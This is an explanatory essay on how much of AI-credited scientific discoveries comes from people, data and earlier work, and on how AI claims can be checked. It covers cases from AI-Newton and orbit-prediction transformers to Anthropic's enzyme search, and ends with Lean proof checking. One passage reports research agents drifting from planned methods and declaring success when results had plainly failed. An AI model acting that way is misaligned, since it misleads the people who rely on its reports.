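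The researchers had to fix two problems to get this to work. At first the networks shrank all the numbers towards zero, which made the prediction errors tiny, so the researchers began measuring each error relative to the distance moved. Then the space of positions came out folded, like a towel dropped on the floor, and training could not unfold it. To give the folds room to open, the researchers let the networks use five numbers per frame instead of two. After training, two combinations of the five accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation, so the researchers kept only those two.

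Finally, AI Feynman searched for formulas giving the rocket's acceleration in terms of its position and velocity for five types of motion: with no force, under gravity, in a magnetic field and under each of two spring-like forces. The researchers then shifted, rotated and rescaled the coordinates to make the five laws as simple as possible overall. This recovered the laws that had generated the videos, apart from a small error in one constant.

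Udrescu and Tegmark describe the method as having "no input besides the raw video". They gave it no coordinates, but they did give it hints through their choice of data and design. Each video showed one rocket that never turned, and each training set of 3,000 to 5,000 frames contained only one type of motion. The researchers used two previous frames because they knew laws of motion involve acceleration and no higher rate of change. The acceleration penalty treats steady motion in a straight line as the simplest case, which is close to Newton's first law. These hints are much weaker than a column of coordinates, but they make the result readable by steering the networks towards the kind of coordinates physicists use.

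### Counting the variables in a fire

People had supplied the variables for Lipson's earlier program. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), a Columbia University group that included Lipson, began with the more basic question of how many variables a system has. They used videos of nine systems, from a single pendulum to a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, although only two are needed to describe a pendulum's state, its angle and angular velocity.

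They first trained a network to predict the next frames from a compressed description of the current ones, which makes each moment of the video a point in a space with many dimensions. They then estimated the number of variables, d, from how the points were spread out. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance from any point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance, and if they lie on a surface, the number quadruples. With d variables, it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. A second network then compressed the description into d numbers.

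A rigid double pendulum has four variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program estimated 4.7, which Lipson considered close enough. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gave 4, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5. The correct count therefore depended on a fact about mechanics, although the researchers say the method uses no prior knowledge of the physics.

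The method also gave the correct number of variables, six, for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. It gave eight for an air dancer (the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships), eight for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for these three.

The researchers could not fully interpret the variables even for the rigid double pendulum. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers found no good match for the other two among velocities, energies and various combinations. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. This is expected because many sets of variables describe a system equally well. For example, the sum and difference of two angles contain the same information as the angles themselves.

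Chen and colleagues showed that the four variables contained the familiar angles and velocities, at least roughly. They used labelled examples to train another network to translate the variables into those quantities. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two velocities. But this method works only if people already know which quantities to look for, and they don't know that for the fire.

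The variables can still be tested by their predictions. Long predictions that passed through the small set of variables stayed stable, while those that used 64 or 8,192 numbers soon broke down into blurred or empty images. However, Chen and colleagues found that the usual measure, average error per pixel, can be misleading. It can be lower for an empty background than for a clear picture with the pendulum slightly out of place.

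### What AI-Newton started with

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents physical concepts and writes them as explicit formulas. The researchers say it works "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". The table lists what they gave it.

| Supplied | Contents |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 46 simulated set-ups with balls, springs and slopes, covering free motion, collisions, oscillations, falling and orbits |
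| Starting quantities | the positions of balls and the distances between them, the lengths of springs, and time |
| Layout | which objects take part and how they are connected |
| Operations | arithmetic, powers, derivatives, gradients, and sums over all objects of one type |
| Types of concept | changing quantities, fixed properties of an object, and universal constants |
| Types of law | an expression that stays constant, or one that always equals zero |

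AI-Newton started without the concepts of mass, energy or force, and without any law of motion. It defined a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretched. It found that kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide, but not when a spring is involved. It then looked for a simple term that would make the law hold with springs too, and found the energy stored in a spring. In ten test runs, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and a version of Newton's second law.

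The built-in language, however, contains a good deal of physics. Its template for fixed properties assumes that an object has properties that can be measured in one experiment and used in another, which is most of the idea of mass. The system also looks specifically for quantities that stay constant, and its experiments include only elastic and gravitational forces, so friction never hides the conservation of energy.

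The gradient, which measures how a quantity changes from place to place, is the clearest example. In AI-Newton's second law, mass times acceleration plus the gradients of the potential energies equals zero. For a ball on a slope, the gradient can be defined in several ways. Fang and colleagues chose the definition that gives the part of gravity acting along the slope, which a physicist would use to work out how the ball accelerates. They say they did so partly because it makes laws of motion on a surface easier to find.

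The claim of no prior physical knowledge is therefore true only in a narrow sense, because AI-Newton was given the form that the laws of mechanics take, though not the laws themselves. In its favour, the data contained random errors, and AI-Newton still found the important laws when the researchers removed some of the experiments at random. The equivalent test of the language would be to remove the gradient, or the template for fixed properties, and see which laws AI-Newton still finds.

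### Had an orbit predictor learned gravity?

Many AI models learn to predict without producing a formula, so researchers have to test indirectly whether a model has learned a law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran such a test with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a series. Its predictions were extremely accurate (R² above 0.9999), even for solar systems it had not seen.

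Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's law of gravitation applies to much more than orbits. According to the law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. They fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further) on the true forces at one percent of the points in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

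They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
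| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict forces from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find it.

The table is better evidence that the transformer's predicted forces followed no simple law than that they followed five strange ones, so the formulas shouldn't be read as laws it was using. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and these contain sines and cosines because the researchers allowed them among its six operations. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's, which was never more than 0.001 in the simulations, the formula for Galaxy 2 gives 0.5403 for every planet.

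Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor too. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is little evidence of how they would perform.

#### Two replies

Two papers from February 2026 argue that the result came from how Vafa and colleagues built and tested the model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. It therefore couldn't work out distances accurately enough to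 learn a law that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise to keep long predictions stable. They then used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. When a model could use 100 past positions, the probes estimated the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they estimated the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

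Changing one setting could make the model more like Kepler or more like Newton. The Kepler-like version made better predictions, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing the one with the poorer representation of force. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because Newton's laws need only two, so the setting was also a hint from physics. They also gave every star the same mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on the star's mass.

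Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that the fine-tuning destroyed what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a simple probe to read the force from it. The probe's values had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. The same probe reached only 0.45 on the raw positions, so most of the force calculation happened in the network rather than the probe. They also found that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which may have caused the network to discard information that the fine-tuning task didn't require.

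Fine-tuning can also make it look as if a network had already learned something when it had not. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. The simple probe found almost nothing in them, but after fine-tuning, their energy predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the correct values. The networks had apparently learned to predict the energy during the test.

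This is a serious objection to the original test, but it doesn't show that the model had learned Newton's law. The forces recovered by the probe were still wrong by about 25 percent on average, and symbolic regression on them gave 1/r² plus a leftover term, without the correct dependence on the masses. Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that a probe can find information that a model never uses. The model probably contained a rough version of the force but could not apply it to a new task.

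### Newer models

Some newer models do better when tested on whether their predictions obey a law. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six video-generating models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for reproducing the videos, not for obeying an equation.

The hardest test used the fact that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, by 7.1 percent when the angle increases from 10 to 60 degrees. This effect was almost invisible in the training videos, where the non-linear part of the motion made up only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement. Five of the six models reproduced it when they received two seconds of earlier motion. Only one reproduced it from a single frame, and only in three of four attempts. In another model's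 video, the lamp hung motionless at 60 degrees.

Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever form the law takes inside the model. This criterion avoids the dispute about probes, and meeting it is a stronger result than accurate prediction alone. But the researchers used the pendulum equation both to generate the training videos and to design the tests, so they already knew that the swing should slow down and by how much.

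Finding hidden variables is harder when nobody knows the law in advance. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and Melchior (2026) asked eleven leading language models to work out the laws of simulated worlds with altered physics. The models chose their own experiments and submitted both an explanation and a program. In May 2026, the strongest passed in only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed when they had to uncover a hidden structure.

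### What an overseer can check

When people supply a program's variables, its results are readable, but they are also partly human work. When AI-Newton defines mass by the stretch of a spring, a reader can repeat the measurement, check the units and trace the definition through every law that uses it. The reader can also see that people provided the spring, the ball and the idea of a fixed property.

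Learned variables may depend less on human choices, but most of these checks don't work on them. An overseer can't check the units of a number with no known meaning, or notice that a term cancels out of an equation nobody has written down. Comparing two runs doesn't help much either if each run produces different variables.

The overseer can still test whether the variables give good predictions in new cases. For the fire, this could mean filming another fire, or changing the fuel or the draught, and checking the predictions from the 24 variables. Such tests can show that the variables work under those conditions, but it is hard to say which other conditions need testing without knowing what the variables represent.

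## How much of a recent AI discovery came from people and earlier work?

People and earlier work often contribute more to a discovery credited to AI than its announcement suggests, but nobody has yet measured how much. People curated BACON's runs by choosing the question, variables, data, search space, settings and what to report, and these six points of curation apply to AI agents too. Language models add a seventh source, their training text, which includes much of the scientific literature and may include people's conversations with earlier models.

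This seventh source is the hardest to inspect. Anyone can look at the two columns of numbers given to BACON, but even the company that trained a language model may struggle to identify which documents led to a particular idea.

### Repeats beside a known enzyme

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery is a combination of elements in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It includes the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to that gene are a partner gene and an array, a stretch of DNA in which a sequence repeats at even intervals. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

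The array looks like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, an array stores the guide sequences that determine which DNA the system attacks.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team gave the agents one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

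The discovery of ART began when an agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. This is the best evidence for the agents' own contribution, because their brief was to find enzyme systems and the agent decided that the repeats mattered. BACON could not have done anything similar, because it analysed only the columns of data it was given.

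### What people supplied to the search

The table divides the work between people and agents.

| Point of curation | People and earlier work | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find new reverse transcriptase systems | Which enzymes to examine closely |
| Variables | Protein and DNA sequences | Repeats as a feature worth noting |
| Data | The protein database, and published RNA measurements from one phage | None |
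| Search space | Reverse transcriptases and whatever lies near them | New tasks, including the side path |
| Settings | The choice of model, and the pairing of a worker with a reviewer | How to score candidates |
| What to report | Choosing ART from the reports and announcing it | Reducing thousands of candidates to 19 reports |

The question contributed a great deal to the discovery. Bacteria often use reverse transcriptases to defend themselves against viruses, so biologists already had reason to expect interesting systems around them. Restricting the search to these enzymes also cut the number of clusters from 1.9 billion to about 200,000, a factor of nearly 10,000, before any agent had to judge what was interesting. The physicists in Schaffer's sample had helped BACON in the same way by naming the two variables.

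Anthropic's documents differ on what people did next. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the announcement says the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But the technical report describes a search that agents ran without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

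"Autonomous" fairly describes how an agent came to flag the repeats, if the technical report is accurate, but not everything Anthropic now knows about them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such systems do grunt work very well when experts direct them.

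Specialists may also have contributed before the search began. Anthropic says a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory experiments. It would help to know whether that training covered reverse transcriptases, and whether the people who wrote the brief also chose the training material.

### Is a pattern without a function a discovery?

Nobody knows what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that phages copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The phage probably uses them, since it makes so much of them. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

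The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that the post spread widely and that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard for discovery now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a new biological mechanism.

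The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers first noticed its repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show until 2007 that they are part of a bacterial immune system. Most of the work came after the first observation, as Harrington says, but it would not have happened without it.

Most law-discovery programs also find regularities without explaining them. By that standard, ART can count as a discovery, but only of a pattern. Calling it a "system" goes further, because it implies that the enzyme, the partner and the array work together. They sit side by side in the DNA, which suggests that they do, and an experiment could test this by disabling one part and observing the others.

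### Had somebody already found it?

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had not published its work, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

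Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* ("A Spanish biologist also suspects that AI has robbed him"), reports that Mestre described the system in 2022, but Mestre told the *Times* only that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was already in the literature, so any dispute over priority is about the repeats and the partner gene.

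Anthropic denied the suspicion. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said that it knew of no published work describing ART, which doesn't contradict Mestre, since his work was unpublished. He may have found the pattern first and Claude may have found it independently.

Mestre was more cautious later. He told CNN in October that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic posted its paper to the preprint server bioRxiv on October 11. Recul reported that, as of mid-October, outsiders still could not compare the two sets of evidence because Mestre's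 remained private.

The match between the findings is weak evidence of copying, because two careful searches of a shared database should both find a pattern that is real and visible in it. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence, and so would a shared arbitrary choice, such as the nickname "jumbotron" turning up in an agent's notes.

The agent's log somewhat supports Anthropic's account, since it apparently shows the agent finding the repeats in raw DNA and then checking them. But the log can't rule out that something in the model's training led the agent to examine that enzyme. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's terms and sequences. The auditor could also give the model the enzyme's name, without any DNA or internet access, and ask what lies next to its gene, much as Huang and colleagues gave models variable names without data.

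The AI may have had sources other than Mestre's chats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system that was similar in some ways. Some of what specialists know gets into talks, theses and papers on related subjects, and a model can learn from these even if none of them describes the discovery.

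### A hypothesis whose parts were already published

The AI co-scientist is a clearer case because one of the documents it received is known. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents the system, a group of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. One test used a question that José Penadés and Tiago Costa's team at Imperial College London had already answered in unpublished work.

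The Imperial team wanted to know why nearly identical cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, turn up in different bacterial species. cf-PICIs make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The team's experiments had shown that cf-PICIs can use tails from many kinds of phage. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

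Le Page then reported in *New Scientist* (2025) that the system had received a 2023 paper by the team. The paper's title says that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. Penadés told him that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had combined them.

A small but real step remained. In 2023 the team thought that the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but it later found that they also pick up tails outside the cell. Le Page suggested that the co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the limit that had held the researchers back. That would still be useful, since people often fail to drop their own assumptions. But the researchers who set the test knew that the question had an answer, and they attached a paper that contained most of it, which a scientist with an open problem wouldn't know to do.

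### One accepted paper out of three

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) raises the question of how much the result depended on people selecting from the system's output. The paper describes a system that Yamada and colleagues, mostly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, built to carry out machine learning research from the idea to the finished manuscript. They submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major conference, with the organizers' agreement. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

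People had not edited the text, but experts had picked the three papers they judged best from a larger number that the system produced. The success rate of one in three applies only to those papers, and the rate for everything the system wrote could be far lower. If the experts had chosen from 30 papers, for example, and none of the other 27 deserved acceptance, the rate would be one in 30.

The workshop was also a favourable choice. It invited papers about ideas that had not worked, and the accepted paper reported a failed attempt to improve how neural networks generalize. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Sakana said that none of the three papers met its own standard for the main conference.

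### Protein designs with the failures included

Anthropic disclosed much more about an earlier biology project. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes how two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

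Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. The success rate was 22 to 35 percent, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical projects.

Anthropic lists the many things people supplied. The models received a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a collection of papers, internet access and the specialist design programs already used in the field. They could use up to 12,500 hours of high-end graphics processor time in a 48-hour session, enough to keep about 260 processors running throughout. Once the models started, people only approved access requests, kept the machines running and ordered the proteins.

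The post also reports the failures. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to work. Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed on a target where Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic says it doesn't know why. According to a footnote, Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive. If that target is counted as a failure, the models succeeded on 14 of 16.

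Most of the targets are standard ones with published binders, which a model could have read about. Anthropic included two from recent design competitions so that Claude could not draw on recorded successes for those targets. Claude also had to check that every design was original.

The post leaves the cause of the success partly unclear. Mythos Preview had a success rate of 35.1 percent when it worked on one target at a time, compared with 26.7 percent when it worked on 13 in a shared session. But each separate target had a budget of up to 2,500 processor hours, while the shared session had 12,500 for all 13, or about 960 each. The improvement could have come from the extra computing as much as from the narrower focus.

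The comparison with typical projects is also loose. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 percent, so an average depends heavily on which targets people choose. It would be better to give a human expert or a simple script the same targets, design programs and computing budget. Comparing those results with Claude's would show what Claude added to the tools.

Outsiders can at least examine the protein designs, because Adaptyv and Anthropic released the sequences with the laboratory results. Anthropic also published its prompts. An equivalent release for the enzyme search would include the brief, all 19 reports and the logs of the 949 sessions.

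### Removing one input and running again

The most direct way to measure what an input contributed is to remove it and repeat the run. Testers have already done the reverse with equation-finding programs by adding irrelevant variables. Google could withhold the 2023 paper from the co-scientist and see whether it still proposes the same hypothesis. Anthropic could give its agents the same database with a broader task, such as finding unusual groups of genes in phages, and see whether they still reach ART.

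One run without the input isn't enough to show that the input mattered, because agents behave differently each time. Suppose the original enzyme search had only a 30 percent chance of finding ART, which is plausible for a result that came from a side path. A single rerun would then miss it 70 percent of the time even if the input made no difference. Nine reruns would all miss it about 4 percent of the time, so nine failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that the input mattered. They would use about 1.9 billion tokens, nine times as many as the original search.

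A removal test can also miss the importance of an input that is available from more than one place. If the co-scientist's underlying model was trained on the 2023 paper, or could find it online, removing the paper from the prompt might change nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude that the paper was unimportant.

Removal tests also don't yield a percentage. The agents needed the protein database to find anything, and the database would have produced no reports without them, so a test that removed either one would assign it all the credit. Lenat had to use judgment to divide the credit for EURISKO's fleets, and no removal test can replace that judgment.

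### Counting every run

Reporting every attempt shows how much of a success came from selection. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports all four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of six AI agents, each handling a stage of the research. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author.

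Trehan and Chopra described all four of their attempts, including three that show where AI systems for writing papers break down. Under pressure to get something working, the agents drifted from the planned method towards simpler or more familiar ones. They also lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks, and sometimes declared success when the results had plainly failed. These observations may not hold for newer models, but reporting failed attempts alongside successful ones is still useful. If the paper had described only the fourth attempt, readers would have seen an AI system that writes acceptable papers and none of these problems.

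Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. One success in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. A team also has some freedom in what it counts as an attempt. It may abandon an idea after an hour, or change the prompt when it restarts a crashed run. If it doesn't record these as attempts, the success rate it reports will be too high.

A complete list of runs also doesn't show how much of each result came from the system and how much came from people and earlier work. A system could succeed in ten runs out of ten because its prompt contains the answer. For the enzyme search, a list would show whether Anthropic ran other searches that found nothing, but not how much the choice of reverse transcriptases helped.

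### Training only on old text

Neither method can remove what a model learned in training. That requires training a new model without the relevant text, most simply by using only documents from before the discovery.

Materials scientists tried predicting discoveries from earlier papers before today's language models existed. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on the abstracts of papers published up to a given year, so that it learned which words occur in similar contexts. They then took materials that researchers had not yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, and ranked them by how closely their names were associated with the word "thermoelectric". Across 18 different cutoff years, the top 50 materials were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied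 material to appear in thermoelectric research within the next five years.

So the older literature contained usable hints about later work. But the score measures what scientists went on to study, and they may have been following the same hints. It is weaker evidence of whether the materials were any good.

In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Michael Hla trained a language model from scratch on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. When he gave it observations from landmark experiments, it sometimes produced part of the right idea, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy. The model did not develop either theory, and Hla considered it too small to reason properly.

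The failure is weak evidence of what AI can do, because far less text survives from before 1900 than modern models are trained on. The partial successes also call for caution. Hla chose the observations knowing which ones had turned out to matter, while a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. Giving BACON the right two columns was the same kind of curation. A model that produces many vague statements will also produce a few that a modern reader recognizes as correct, as Lenat recognized numbers in AM's lists.

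Later information can enter a model's training through wrongly dated documents. It can also enter when the raw model is trained to answer questions, if a modern model writes the practice examples or grades the answers.

A date limit also can't separate people's contribution from the machine's, because everything published before the date is still human work. It can only show that the last step was not in the training text. That would still be useful in the enzyme dispute, where the limit would have to fall before Mestre's chats about the repeats, not just before a paper was published. If a model trained only on earlier text found ART in the same database, his chats could not have been necessary. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret unless the model was otherwise as capable as Mythos 5, since an older model might fail only because it is weaker.

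## Which AI-generated claims can people check?

People can check some AI-generated claims in less than a second, while others take years of experiments. The effort depends mostly on the kind of claim, and hardly at all on whether a person or a machine produced it. The table lists six kinds of claim, starting with the easiest to check.

| Claim | How people check it | Cost of a check | What stays uncertain |
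|---|---|---|---|
| The solution to a puzzle, such as the factors of a large number | Put it back into the puzzle | Under a second | Almost nothing |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker and read the statement it proved | Computer time, plus minutes to days of reading | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| A proof in ordinary language | Read it closely and rewrite it | Days to years of experts' time | Errors that every reader missed |
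| A fitted law | Compare it with a new observation | Often small | Whether it holds in cases nobody has tried |
| A new material | Make it and analyse it | Days to years | Whether the analysis identified it correctly |
| A new drug | Give it to patients in a trial | Years | Rare side effects and long-term results |

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks ways of checking claims by strength of evidence, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that run on a computer and by physical experiments, and with human judgment near the bottom. On that ranking, a person's reading of a proof is weaker evidence than an experiment, though it usually takes fewer resources.

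### Answers that certify themselves

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. The company behind the method published a list of challenge numbers to measure how hard this is. On September 19, 2026, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis, working with Claude, factored one of them. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors.

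That short page is all the evidence anyone needs to check the claim. A reader can do part of the check on a pocket calculator. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, whose product is 286,485,269,391. Its last six digits, 269391, match those of RSA-896. This partial check would catch almost any honest mistake, but a cheat could easily invent two numbers with the right endings. Multiplying the full factors rules out cheating too, and a computer can do it in less than a millionth of a second.

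Finding the factors took far more computation. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, it took ten days and about 30 years of graphics processor time, or roughly 1,100 processors running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to those processors. People and earlier work therefore contributed a great deal, but none of this affects whether the factors are correct.

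The factors of RSA-896 do not show what else the method could break. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) notes that this factorization was the second record in 16 days, but that RSA-2048, a much larger number, is still out of reach of ordinary computers.

Some counterexamples in mathematics are easy to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can confirm with a few minutes of arithmetic. But other counterexamples are complicated objects, and it takes a long proof to show that they contradict the conjecture.

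### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a proof is complete. OpenAI and the company Axiom Math used a checker called Lean for the proofs described below. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

For example, proving in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even requires writing three things.

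1. A definition: a number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k.
2. A statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. A proof: a = k + k and b = m + m for some whole numbers k and m. Then a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m), so k + m is the number that the definition asks for.

Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, goes through the proof and accepts each step only if it follows from a definition, an axiom (a basic assumption) or something already checked. In this proof, it would confirm that k + m is a whole number and that each rearrangement uses a valid rule of addition. If the author had proposed k × m instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof because the equation would not follow.

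This means nobody has to trust the proof's author. A language model can guess at steps and fail thousands of times without harm, because the kernel accepts only complete proofs. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is small, everyone who uses Lean relies on it, and a sceptic can check the same proof with an independently written kernel.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement is the one people intended. If the definition above allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even. The kernel would still accept the theorem, which would be true but useless.

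Some of Lean's conventions make slips like this easier. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean.

A reader should also look at the axioms, because an author could add one that assumes the hard part of the theorem, or fill a gap in the proof with the placeholder "sorry". Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and this list shows whether the proof uses either one.

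These checks require much less reading than the proof itself. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release whose files list the main results, their locations and the axioms each one uses. A person checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read, compared with 249 pages of mathematics. The files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not yet begun.

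Somebody still has to read the formal statements to check that they match the original problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, of which 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

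Some statements take longer to read than others. One October result says that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is only nine lines. The statement also takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a shared library that many mathematicians use, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick.

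A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if creases are allowed but not if the match has to be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also claim that infinitely many exist, but the Lean proof may not cover that claim.

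### A new proof and an old one

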